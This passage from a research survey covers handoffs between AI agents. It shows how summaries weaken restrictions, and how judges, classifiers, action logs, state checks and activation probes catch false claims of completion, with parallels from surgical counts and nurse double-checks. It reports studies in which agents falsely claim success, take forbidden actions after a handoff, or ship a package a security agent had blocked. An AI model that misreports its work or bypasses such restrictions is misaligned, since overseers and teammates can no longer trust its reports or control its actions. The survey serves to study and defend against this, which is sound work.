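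GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, about the same as with the plain request. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, apparently because a longer note has room for raw observations. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's working context and writing every new summary from that record.

These notes had to convey rules, and a count like "6,000 records copied" is much easier to pass on than a rule nobody has worked out yet. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in games it could solve within two lives. A chain of notes will therefore probably preserve a count quite well, but it is more likely to lose the cause of an error that three agents each met once. The fourth agent may then repeat a fix that has already failed.

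### Restrictions that turn into remarks

Some unfinished work must be completed before anything else may happen. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, by Yiheng Sun, Huifei Wang and colleagues (2026), tested whether a handoff preserves that condition. In each episode, a reviewer with access to the full policy identified a missing requirement, a writer produced the handoff, and a final agent chose an action based on the handoff without seeing the full policy.

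In one example, the task was to send a vendor summary before a deadline, and the reviewer noted that the required security approval was missing. The handoff writer called the approval a formality that someone could complete afterwards. The final agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the summary anyway. It was mistaken about whether the approval could wait, not about whether it existed.

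The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations, and the reviewer was right in all of them. Its conditions encouraged the writer to weaken the restriction in different ways. The examples below are invented for the migration, where the original instruction is "Do not delete the old table until someone has counted the new one".

| Kind of rewrite | Invented example | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
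|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original instruction | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several handoffs | "Copy done, count pending." | 97% | 32% |
| Leaving the duty to the next agent | "Whoever deletes the table can confirm the count." | 77% | 61% |
| Repeated assurance of low risk | "Everyone agrees the copy looks fine." | 76% | 33% |
| Fitting the restriction into a plan | "Delete at 3 pm, and count first if there is time." | 65% | 29% |
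| Citing an earlier case | "The last migration went through without a count." | 38% | 24% |

Ordinary shortening was enough to lead to forbidden actions. In a separate comparison, a normal two-step handoff weakened the restriction every time, and the final agent chose the forbidden action in 54% of cases. A light summary weakened the restriction in 25% of cases and led to no forbidden actions.

The researchers then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by stating that the action must not go ahead yet, what has to happen first, who can resolve it, and what the agent may safely do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. A related test added these details to newly written handoffs one at a time. Stating that the action must stop reduced forbidden actions from 81% to zero, but stating only the missing requirement left them at 73%. A list of open tasks may therefore fail to protect the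 old table unless it also states that nobody may delete the table yet.

Sun and colleagues told the final agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. The forbidden-action rates therefore reflect these instructions as well as the models' own tendencies. The rates also varied greatly by model. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in the main experiment, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 58% of its episodes. Because the researchers invited the weakening, the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

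### Finishing only what remains

A successor with an accurate account of the past can still repeat a finished step or overlook an open one. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure to prevent both. In its example, an agent must pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model selects invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, and the payment goes through. A second model takes over before anyone has sent the receipt. It mustn't pay again or switch to another invoice, and it mustn't report success until the receipt has been sent.

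The procedure has six steps:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, the system lists what is fixed and what is open. It uses the original request, the history, the current state and the receipts that the tools returned. Here the choice of invoice and the payment are fixed. Sending the receipt, a file called txn7.pdf, is open. Another payment is forbidden. The system then freezes the list, so the successor can't make a task disappear by failing to mention it.
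2. The successor plans everything that remains, working in a copy of the environment if one is available. It might plan to send the receipt, check that it arrived and then report success. No real email goes out at this stage.
3. The system notes which open task each planned action covers and where each action gets its information. The delivery check, for instance, must use the identifier of the real email, not that of the practice one.
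4. The system compares the whole plan with the frozen list. The planned actions must together cover every open task, and none may undo or repeat fixed work. A plan that never sends the receipt fails here, before the successor has changed anything.
5. The system carries out the approved plan for real and checks the tool's receipt after each action.
6. It reports success only when real evidence covers every task on the list. If something goes wrong after a real change, the attempt ends, and a later attempt must draw up a new list from the new state. The system doesn't undo what has already happened.

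The fourth step can detect a missing email that nobody planned to send. Simpler safeguards, such as a rule that checks one action at a time or an idempotent payment request, can stop a second payment but can't detect that kind of omission.

Deng and colleagues tested the procedure on five sets of tasks, including the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench. A cheap model started each task and a stronger one took over if necessary. With GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, the pair completed 70.8% of tasks on average, against 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, at about 35% of the cost. They also removed parts of the procedure to see what each contributed:

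| How the stronger model continued | Average success |
|---|---|
| It simply took over | 58.9% |
| It also received the frozen list | 62.1% |
| It also planned the whole remainder first | 65.4% |
| The system also checked the plan and the real receipts | 70.8% |

These scores count completed tasks, so they don't show how many duplicate payments or forgotten emails the procedure prevented. In a separate count, 25 of the 43 plans that the system rejected had left an open task uncovered.

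The procedure depends on the first list, which in an audit contained 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required. The six it missed were updates that the conversation implied without naming the item concerned. Later checks caught four of these, and the other two ended in false reports of completion. The procedure also keeps the first model's accepted choices, even bad ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 started the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol finished them, the pair scored five points below Sol alone.

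### A handoff note for the customer table

In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software filled in facts such as the changed files and the latest test result, and a model added its understanding of the problem, its doubts and its advice. A note for the migration could be divided the same way. In this invented example, agent A's script has stopped at a faulty record, and the shop's staff have already corrected some addresses in the new table.

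| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Copy every customer record to the new table, then delete the old table. |
| Observed at 11:40 | The old table has 10,000 records and the new one has 6,000, according to a count of each. The script stopped at record 6,001 with the error "postcode missing". No copy is running. |
| Tried | Agent A ran the script again from record 6,001 and got the same error. It has not tried anything else. |
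| Do not repeat | Do not copy records 1 to 6,000 again. Staff have corrected addresses in the new table, and a second copy would overwrite them. |
| Still open | Resolve the missing postcode. Copy the remaining 4,000 records and any customers added since 11:40. |
| Stop | Do not delete the old table until every customer number in it also appears in the new table and the database manager has approved the deletion. Until then, keep both tables and ask the manager. |
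| Agent A's opinion, not checked | Record 6,001 is probably the only one without a postcode. The first 6,000 records look fine, but agent A compared only their number, not their contents. |
| Evidence | The file migration.log contains every command and result, including the two counts. |

The time matters because the counts can go out of date as quickly as a printed hospital sheet, so B should run them again before it continues. If B also has to hand the work on, it should write its own note from the log and the current tables, so that A's guess about the postcode doesn't get reported as fact two notes later.

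The "observed" entry is most useful if software fills it in directly from the database. If agent A types the number 6,000 itself, the entry is another of A's claims about its own work, and B has no more reason to believe it than any other report.

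## Which checks catch a false claim of completion?

An agent can check a teammate's claim of completion by reading the report critically, reviewing the record of what the teammate did, or testing the resulting state. If it has access to the teammate's model, it can also examine the model's internal activity. Researchers have tried all four methods on AI agents, with very different results.

### Asking another model to read the transcript

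A common check is to give the transcript to a second language model, called a judge, and ask whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 of the tau2-bench customer-service runs. Each judge gave a verdict and a level of confidence, which Advani converted into a score for how suspicious the run looked.

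The measure of a judge's accuracy is called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true success:

AUROC = P(score of false success > score of true success)

A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every false success above every true one scores 1. Advani tried asking the judges to go through the run step by step, giving them a checklist, and hiding some or all of what the agent had written. The best score, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Giving it the benchmark's task specification didn't help.

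In Advani's explanation, judges take confident language as evidence of success. A false announcement of a refund reads just like a true one. Three of the judges scored confidently worded runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome.

Confident language can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judges still scored between 0.48 and 0.61 when they saw only the customer's requests and the tool outputs. They may also have been poor at working out from a long series of database calls whether the final state was right. All five judges are well behind current models, so newer ones might do better.

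### Classifiers trained on past failures

Advani got better results from much simpler classifiers. They counted the words and two-word phrases in each run, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and learned from labelled examples which words and phrases were typical of false success. On tasks that weren't in their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. They took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

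Advani also compared how many false successes each method would catch if a person could review only the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier caught 72% and the best judge 13%, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could therefore have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC doesn't depend on these proportions, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the fairer comparison. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were still false alarms.

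The classifiers depend heavily on training data from the same setting. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting brought the simplest classifier's score back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. But labelling those examples requires comparing the agents' claims with the database, so the classifier relies on earlier checks of the database's state.

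Confident wording can also fool classifiers and judges. When Advani rewrote the closing messages of some honest failures to sound confident, a fifth to a quarter of the verdicts changed for both.

### Following the record of actions

A log of actions is harder to make convincing than a closing message. On AppWorld, the benchmark with simulated apps, Advani's classifier used only the sequence of calls that each agent made to the apps, and reached 0.95. In a typical false success, the agent read a lot of data, such as lists of past payments, but changed nothing before recording "success", while in a typical honest failure, the agent tried several times to place an order.

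This result is weaker than it looks, because every run in the AppWorld set had failed. The classifier was separating agents that had recorded "success" from agents that had recorded "fail", which a lead agent can do by reading the status. It wasn't separating true successes from false ones. For the same reason, the judges' best AppWorld score of 0.54 is poor evidence against them. Since none of the tasks were complete, a perfect judge would have rated all the runs similarly and scored near 0.5.

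A person can read the log too, but in a long session it is hard to find the few actions that matter for a particular claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that makes them easier to find by turning a coding agent's log into a graph. Ordinary software first copies the messages, commands and results from the transcript. A language model then groups them into steps and phases and adds labelled links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim and follow the links back to the files, commands and tests behind it.

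In one demonstration, an agent cleaned air-quality measurements and reported how pollution varied over the day. Its first script crashed because an optional piece of software was missing. The graph linked the final report to the crash, the repair, the successful second run and a table of missing measurements, so a reviewer could check whether the data supported the finding.

Kim and colleagues present two such demonstrations, but neither measures whether reviewers catch more false claims with the graph than without it. The model that draws the links can also make mistakes, so the researchers call the graph "an audit aid rather than a source of truth" and keep the original records available beside it.

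None of this helps if the log leaves something out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to send emails a and b but not email c. If the agent sends all three and omits c from its log, the log looks the same as that of an agent that sent only a and b, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule. A gateway that all email must pass through would have a record of c. Comparing the two records would reveal any email that the agent sent without logging, as well as any that it logged but never sent.

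A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a log, but an unaltered log may still be incomplete (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). *ClaimReceipt* (2026) examines which kinds of record can settle 12 claims from evaluations of AI agents. Transcripts, outcome scores and ordinary signed receipts settled none of them, because each left out something the claims depended on, such as the rules of the test.

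### Testing the resulting state

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a formal reason why better reasoning can't always replace a look at the result. Let h and h′ be two possible histories of the work. Γ(h) is what an agent can observe after history h, and A(h) is the set of next steps that would then be safe and in line with the task. The agent has no reliable way to choose when:

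Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The two histories look the same, but no next step is acceptable in both. In the migration example, agent B may receive the message "customer table migrated" after a full copy or a partial one. B should delete the old table if the copy was full, but finish the job if it was partial. A more capable model might guess right more often, but the message doesn't show which copy was made. Counting the records distinguishes the two cases.

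To measure how much such a postcondition check helps, Wang ran agents in matched pairs. Both runs in a pair used the same task, starting data, fault and model, but only one agent could get evidence of the resulting state. Wang designed the test software to sometimes report success when the required state didn't hold, and sometimes report failure when it did.

Across 144 pairs, the check reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 38). The reduction was larger, at 51.9 points, in 27 pairs where the work was partly done and the software overstated it, though with so few pairs the true figure could be from 26 to 78.

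| Model | Reduction in incorrect final claims (main test) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

The check didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol because the model already reported cautiously and avoided the false claims. It might still help in practice. An agent that reports a payment as unconfirmed has made no false claim, but its teammate still lacks the information to decide whether to pay.

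The software in Wang's test falsely reported failure as well as success, so the test covered both kinds of mistaken belief. A postcondition check can help an agent recognize finished work that was reported as failed, but making the agent more suspicious of success reports can't. The faults were deliberate, so the percentages don't show how often a check would correct an agent in ordinary use.

### The evidence was already in the pictures

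An agent can also have evidence of the resulting state and not use it. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 robot tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or building a toy house from a picture. Most attempts took place in simulation. The agents had to decide for themselves when a task was complete, and in most failed attempts they said it was.

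Bai and colleagues then showed the final camera images that the agents had received in 23 of the tasks to a judge, a model instance that hadn't taken part in the attempt. The judge recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Codex used the same model as the judge, so it could presumably have interpreted the images correctly. Claude Code made 70% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92% of its false claims that way.

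A judge that rejected nearly every claim would also catch most of the false ones, so before using a judge, a team would need to know how often it rejects true claims. Still, these judges seem to have done much better than Advani's. They saw pictures of the outcome, whereas Advani's had to infer it from a transcript, and at least one was a much newer model. We can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered more.

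Checking the state of each step was less useful than checking the final scene. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. The checks matched people's labels 89% of the time but barely changed the agents' final claims. Going by the published percentages, the agents claimed success in 14 of 16 failed attempts without the checks and 13 of 16 with them. A robot can place every block securely and still build the wrong house, which is an example of the end-to-end argument.

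### Looking inside the model

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, look for signs of a false report in the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers from one layer at every step of a task. They combined the numbers from the first step, the last few steps and the final report into a single list, z. A simple formula called a linear probe then estimates the probability that the report is false:

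P(false report) = σ(w · z + b)

The probe multiplies each number in z by a weight from w, sums the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ turns the total into a probability. The researchers set the weights by training the probe on runs they had already labelled.

They used 3,210 runs from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some tasks were the obstructed ones from Guo and colleagues' study, and others were similar tasks in which everything worked. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 on the three models, while no language-model judge exceeded 0.85 on the same runs.

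The estimated risk was often high before the agent had written its report, which leaves time to intervene. When the risk passed 0.5, Xu and colleagues had the agent review its own history for failed tools and undisclosed substitutes. False reports fell from 57% of runs to 16%, averaged over two models and three versions of the prompt. The comparison agents had no such review, so some of the improvement may come from the review itself and not from using the probe to decide when to start it.

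All the false reports in the training data came from obstructed tasks, while some of the honest reports came from tasks without an obstacle. The probe may therefore partly detect that something has gone wrong, rather than that the agent is about to hide it. It also needs labelled runs and access to the model's internal activations, and an agent that receives "done" from another company's agent usually has neither.

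### Surgical counts that were wrongly correct

At the end of an operation, staff count the sponges and instruments to check that none are left inside the patient. *Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery* (Gawande, Studdert and colleagues, 2003) compared 54 patients who had an object left inside them with 235 who had the same kinds of operation but did not. Among the patients with a recorded result, staff had marked the count as correct for 30 of the 34 with an object inside them (88%) and 167 of the 181 without (92%). So in this group, a count marked correct was almost no help in telling who still had an object inside.

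Counts are more useful than this comparison suggests, because when a count leads staff to a missing sponge before they close the incision, the patient never appears in a study of objects left behind. *Counting surgical sponges and instruments can prevent some being left* summarizes a study of 153,263 heart bypass operations, in which discrepancies in the final count identified 77% of retained items and prevented about half. Most discrepancies are false alarms, though. Only 1.6% of them led staff to an object in a patient (Periop Leader, 2008).

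In *Retained surgical sponges* (2018), Steelman, Shaw and colleagues reviewed 319 reports of sponges left in patients. Staff had counted the sponges in 247 of these cases and recorded the count as correct in 199. In nine cases they had also used a detector that picks up a radio signal from a chip in the sponge. The detector found the sponge in eight of the nine, including six in which the count had been recorded as correct, but staff ignored the alarm in one of the eight. In the ninth case, the detector missed a dressing that had no chip.

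A count can be wrong if someone miscounts at the start or the end. The detector doesn't depend on either count, because it responds to the sponge in the patient. Gawande and colleagues made a similar argument for X-raying high-risk patients even after a correct count. But Steelman and colleagues cite a finding that X-rays detect only 67% of retained items.

### Two nurses, one check

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them.

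| Kind of check, where the rules required one | Doses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed: the first nurse shared information that could influence the second | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 (6.5%) |

For these doses, double-checking had no statistically significant link with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

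Westbrook and colleagues found that errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it (odds ratio 0.71). The nurses may have paid more attention to checks they chose to make, but the checks weren't assigned at random, so other differences could explain the result. The study also can't show how well independent checks work, because the researchers observed only 36 where the rules required one. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one.

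Priming can develop from the way a hospital records its checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. Nurses were short of time, and primed checks became a way to get the second signature. The study calls the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole check for a familiar dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true, but a check based on this assumption can miss a dose that is no longer right.

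Two people can also examine an error without recognizing it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had a chance to catch 29 errors during the double-check and caught none. In 14 of those cases, they discussed the step that was wrong.

### What makes a check independent?

A second check is most useful when it is unlikely to repeat the first check's mistake. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on the practice, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared medicine with the original order before looking at the first nurse's conclusion. For AI agents, the equivalent is to give a reviewing agent the user's request and the finished work, but withhold the worker's report until the reviewer has reached a verdict.

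A fresh copy of agent A's model that counts the rows in the new table is a more independent check than a different model that relies on the count in A's log. If that count is wrong, the different model will repeat it. Similarly, the fresh judge in RUIBench could catch Codex's mistakes even though both used the same model, because it started from the images instead of the agent's plan.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as A can still make the same mistakes. If A and its reviewer both misread the request as covering only active customers, the reviewer may count those customers in both tables, find that the numbers match, and approve an incomplete copy. A person who reads the original request, or a test written before the work began, might catch the mistake when another count wouldn't.

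### What a passed test leaves unproved

The second LEDGER demonstration shows how a true statement about tests can cover less than it seems to. An agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, to find the shortest path that visits a series of points in a given order. The first version passed its tests, which covered ordinary paths. The agent then looked at how the library handles points that don't exist, and added a safeguard and another test. If it had stopped at the first version, "all tests passed" would have been true, but no test would have covered missing points.

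*Record Sufficiency* would require some records of decisions to state what they don't establish. Agent B could do the same before it deletes the old customer table:

| Check that has passed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The script ended without an error | It may have skipped records that it couldn't read |
| The new table has 10,000 records | Some customers may be missing while others appear twice |
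| Every customer number in the old table is also in the new one | Addresses and other details may be wrong |
| Every detail matches too | Customers may have joined since the comparison, and only the old table may have their records |

The last check can also fail after a successful copy, because any record that staff have since corrected no longer matches the old one.

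## When should an agent check, and when should it trust?

More thorough checks usually take longer. Counting the rows in the new table takes seconds, but comparing every detail of 10,000 customers with the old table could take hours. An agent that fully rechecked everything its teammates reported would be redoing their work, so agents have to choose which claims to check.

### A rule for deciding

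Suppose agent B has received the message "customer table migrated" and is about to delete the old table. Let:

- q be the chance that the claim is false
- L be the loss B avoids by discovering a false claim before acting on it
- c be the chance that the check catches a false claim
- k be the cost of running the check
- f be the chance that the check wrongly rejects a true claim
- F be the cost of such a false alarm

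If B doesn't check, its expected loss is q·L. If it does, it pays k, still suffers from the false claims that the check misses, and sometimes has to deal with a false alarm. Its expected loss is then k + q·(1 − c)·L + (1 − q)·f·F. The check is worth making when this is the smaller amount, which simplifies to:

q·c·L > k + (1 − q)·f·F

Suppose 7% of such claims are false and losing the records would cost the shop $1,000. A $2 count catches 80% of false claims, but it also rejects 5% of true ones, and each of those rejections wastes $20 of somebody's time. On average the check saves $56 and costs $2.93, so B should make it. If B only wanted to mention the migration in a weekly summary, where a mistake would cost $30, the same check would save $1.68, which is less than it costs, so B should skip it.

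Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a similar condition for a chain of agents. Their model has no false alarms, but it includes g, the chance that the next agent makes a new error of its own:

k ≤ (1 − g)·q·c·L

Correcting B's input helps less if B is likely to ruin the next step anyway. The model is mathematical, and the researchers tested it almost entirely on synthetic data.

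The first rule also covers reports that work is unfinished, with q as the chance that a teammate has already done it. If B is about to pay an invoice that a teammate may have already paid, L is the duplicate payment. If the action is idempotent, L is close to zero and B can repeat it without checking.

### What the word "done" is worth

To use the rule, B needs an estimate of q. The tau2-bench customer-service runs that Advani analysed provide one. Agents succeeded in 8,146 of 9,876 runs, or 82%, and falsely reported success in 616. If every successful agent also said that it had succeeded, the chance of success after hearing "done" is:

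P(success | "done") = 8,146 / (8,146 + 616) ≈ 93%

The other 7% of claims are false. Hearing "done" raises B's estimate of the odds of success from 4.7:1 to about 13:1. The odds grow by a factor of 2.8 because successful agents always report "done", while failing agents do so only 36% of the time. If an agent reported "done" whether or not it had succeeded, the factor would be 1 and B would learn nothing from the report.

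The 7% is an average over very different kinds of work. Advani's counts imply that about 11% of success claims were false in the airline tasks, 12% in retail and 0.4% in telecom. In the robot tasks described earlier, 27% of Claude Opus 5's success claims were false. At that rate, even the check for the weekly summary would be worth making.

B should therefore prefer figures for the same agent on similar work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so a good overall record can mislead.

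### Ten handoffs in a row

A risk of 7% sounds tolerable for one handoff, but it grows quickly over several. If each of n claims is false with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Across ten independent handoffs, each with a 7% chance of a false claim, the chance of at least one false claim is about 52%. If a check catches and repairs 80% of false claims, the risk per handoff falls to 1.4%, and the chance of at least one uncorrected false claim falls to about 13%.

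*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) uses the same formula for a chain of accepted steps and also calculates how many attempts the chain takes when failed steps are retried. With a perfect checker and a worker that fails each attempt with probability ε, a chain of n steps takes n/(1 − ε) attempts on average. At the tau2-bench failure rate of 17.5%, ten steps would take about 12 attempts and 12 checks. False rejections add more attempts. If a result has to pass ten checks and each wrongly rejects 5% of good work, only about 60% of good results get through.

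Later checks can also catch errors that earlier ones missed. In Anand and Singh's chain, each agent checks the work it inherits, and the share of corrupted work settles at:

g / (g + c − g·c)

With new errors in 7% of steps and a catch rate of 80%, the corrupted share is 8.6%. Most of that comes from errors in the latest step, which nobody has checked yet. One more check on the finished product would reduce it to 1.7%, but only if every check examined all the work so far and had an 80% chance of catching each error, including those that earlier checks missed. Without checks, the corrupted share approaches 100% as the chain gets longer.

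### When errors share a cause

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose ten agents base their claims on one log, and the log is wrong 7% of the time. The chance of at least one false claim is then 7% instead of 52%, but when the log is wrong, all ten claims are false.

Extra checks are also less useful when they can fail for the same reason. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of false claims would together miss only 4%, and over ten handoffs the risk would fall from 13% to about 3%. If the second check uses the same faulty counting tool as the first, it may miss the same claims and leave the risk at 13%. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if most agents run on a few underlying models, one flaw could cause many of them to fail together.

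Anand and Singh study an agent that can't see whether its checking tool has broken. It can run a test that uses few resources but becomes unreliable when the tool is faulty, or ask an independent reviewer, which uses more. It uses occasional mismatches to update b, the probability that the tool is faulty. The best policy is often to run the test while b is low and switch once b passes a threshold. The agent may switch to the reviewer, or to no check if the review would use more resources than it would save by preventing errors. This pattern is guaranteed only when the fault affects the check but not the work. Without that restriction, the pattern failed in 9 of 500 randomly chosen cases.

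### How much checking to buy

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) notes that early checks find the obvious errors, while deeper ones require expensive work such as repeating a calculation or consulting an expert. B should therefore compare how much each deeper check saves and costs beyond the one before it. Suppose a full comparison of the tables costs $20 and catches 95% of false claims, while the $2 count catches 80%. The extra 15 points save $10.50 on average but cost $18, so B should stop at the count. If the records were worth $10,000, the extra saving would be $105, and B should make the full comparison.

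For AI agents, checks often use the same budget as the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a handoff in which a fixed number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, must cover the summary, the new agent's work, a verifier and one retry. Verification is worthwhile if an agent with a check and a retry fails no more often than an unchecked agent that uses the tokens for those steps on the work instead. Even a verifier that catches many errors can make failure more likely if it leaves the agent too few tokens to do the work properly.

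A check can also help with later decisions by showing how reliable a teammate is. *JOVE* (2026) describes a system that divides a query into subtasks, then chooses which model does each one and whether to verify the result. Verification there adds cost without changing the current answer. Its only value is in improving later choices of model, so it would be pointless if the models' expected quality were already known. The rule above leaves out this benefit, so it undervalues checks on a new teammate.

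### Making checks compulsory

Agents may not follow a rule about when to check unless something forces them to. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, no agent went back to a source to test a teammate's factual claim, and the researchers conclude that a system without built-in checks "inherits the reliability of its least reliable participant". A chain in which every step has to be right can be even less reliable than that. If ten agents are each right 93% of the time and their errors are independent, they will all be right less than half the time.

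Compulsory checks also need to be able to stop the work. In one of that study's software releases, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway. In the study's auctions, by contrast, the rules gave the item to whoever made the highest authorized bid, so deceptive bidders lost even if nobody detected the deception.

Tomašev and colleagues argue for "safety floors", which are verification steps that agents may not skip in areas such as payments and health data. Without them, agents that compete on price and speed have a reason to drop expensive checks. The researchers also propose that a delegating agent split a task into smaller parts until it can verify each result. They acknowledge drawbacks, including the risk that poorer users won't be able to afford safety. People who receive too many verification requests may also start approving them without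 looking, so a compulsory check can become a formality, like the second signatures on the children's wards.

### The case for trust

Checking routine work can take more effort than the task is worth. Tomašev and colleagues would let short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the formal process. For work that is hard to verify, they propose treating a task as successful unless the delegating agent challenges it within a set period. Both sides put up money, which discourages false claims and frivolous challenges. But an agent that falsely believes the work is done has no reason to challenge it, so the period may expire before anyone notices the error.

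Developers have also found that instructions to verify can be wasteful. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises users to delete lines such as "use a subagent to verify", because the model already checks its own work and the extra checks use tokens without improving quality. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends nearly the opposite for long runs. It advises users to have the model check its work at regular intervals using separate subagents with fresh context, which tend to do better than self-criticism. It also suggests telling the model to compare every progress claim with a tool result, which "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in Anthropic's tests. Neither guide gives figures for these effects.

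The right amount of prompting therefore depends on the model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, tells developers to retest advice written for one model before applying it to another. The warning for Opus 5 is about extra checks on the model's own work. It doesn't show that Opus 5 can safely accept what teammates report, and Anthropic's internal evidence suggested that the model sometimes passes on subagents' claims without verifying them.

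Sometimes B can't check at all, because the evidence is in another organization's workspace. It still doesn't have to act on the claim. If G is what B gains by acting on a true claim, acting is worthwhile only when:

(1 − q)·G > q·L

At q = 7% and L = $1,000, G has to be more than about $75. Deleting the old table might save $5 a month in storage, so B should keep it and ask A for evidence, such as the row counts and the log.

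### Checking at random

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) describes a borrower who knows how much a project earned and a lender who can find out only through an audit, which the borrower pays for. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract sets a constant repayment and requires an audit only when the borrower reports poor results, which is what a dishonest borrower would want to report. An AI agent rewarded for apparent success is instead tempted to claim success, so its teammates should concentrate their checks on those claims and can more safely accept its admissions of failure.

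Townsend then shows that random audits can do better than the fixed rule. An audit that follows every low report deters lying by more than it needs to, so the two sides can agree to skip some audits and save their cost while honesty still pays. Suppose a worker gains s from a false claim and loses P if a check exposes it. With checks on a random share p of claims, honesty pays when:

p·c·P > s

If the penalty is 20 times the gain and a check catches 80% of false claims, checking about one claim in 16 is enough.

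*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an organization that commits to inspecting a random 10% of the code modules that have passed an initial evaluation. In one version of the problem, the organization can always reduce its expected costs by inspecting less often and paying more when an inspection goes well. Taken to its limit, this strategy is impractical because the worker would almost never be paid but would occasionally be owed more than any real budget could cover.

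Audits deter a worker only if the threat of being checked changes its behaviour. A language model could respond to that threat only if the audits affected its training or appeared in its instructions. Audits also do little about honest mistakes. If an agent checks a random 10% of claims and catches 80% of the false ones among them, it finds 8% of all false claims, which lowers the risk over ten handoffs only from 52% to 49%.

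Random checks are still useful for estimating q. If 100 of them find 7 false claims, the true rate is probably between 3% and 14%, assuming the checks are accurate. Checking only suspicious claims would give a biased estimate. Townsend also assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy and partial verification among the problems it leaves open.

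### Checking before irreversible steps

An agent can also save its checks for actions it can't undo. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 to continue unless the next step is destructive or irreversible, the scope changes, or it needs something only the user can provide. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction for failures. The system may automatically give a failed task to another agent if the task is reversible, but a failure in an irreversible, critical task should stop the work or go to a person.

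If the shop has a tested backup, a mistaken deletion might cost $40 of staff time instead of $1,000. The count would then save $2.24 on average, less than the $2.93 it costs, so a tested backup can replace a check.

Irreversible steps can be hard to recognize. Deleting a table is obviously irreversible, but running a finished copy again looks harmless and can permanently overwrite addresses that staff have corrected. Checking late is also harder. If B waits until just before the deletion, it has to check everything that earlier agents did, and by then a mistake from the first handoff may have spread through all the later work.

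### Letting somebody else see the result

A designer can avoid adding a check by arranging the work so that someone sees the outcome anyway. The evidence comes mainly from the telecom tasks in tau2-bench, where the customer could check the phone and false claims of success were rare.

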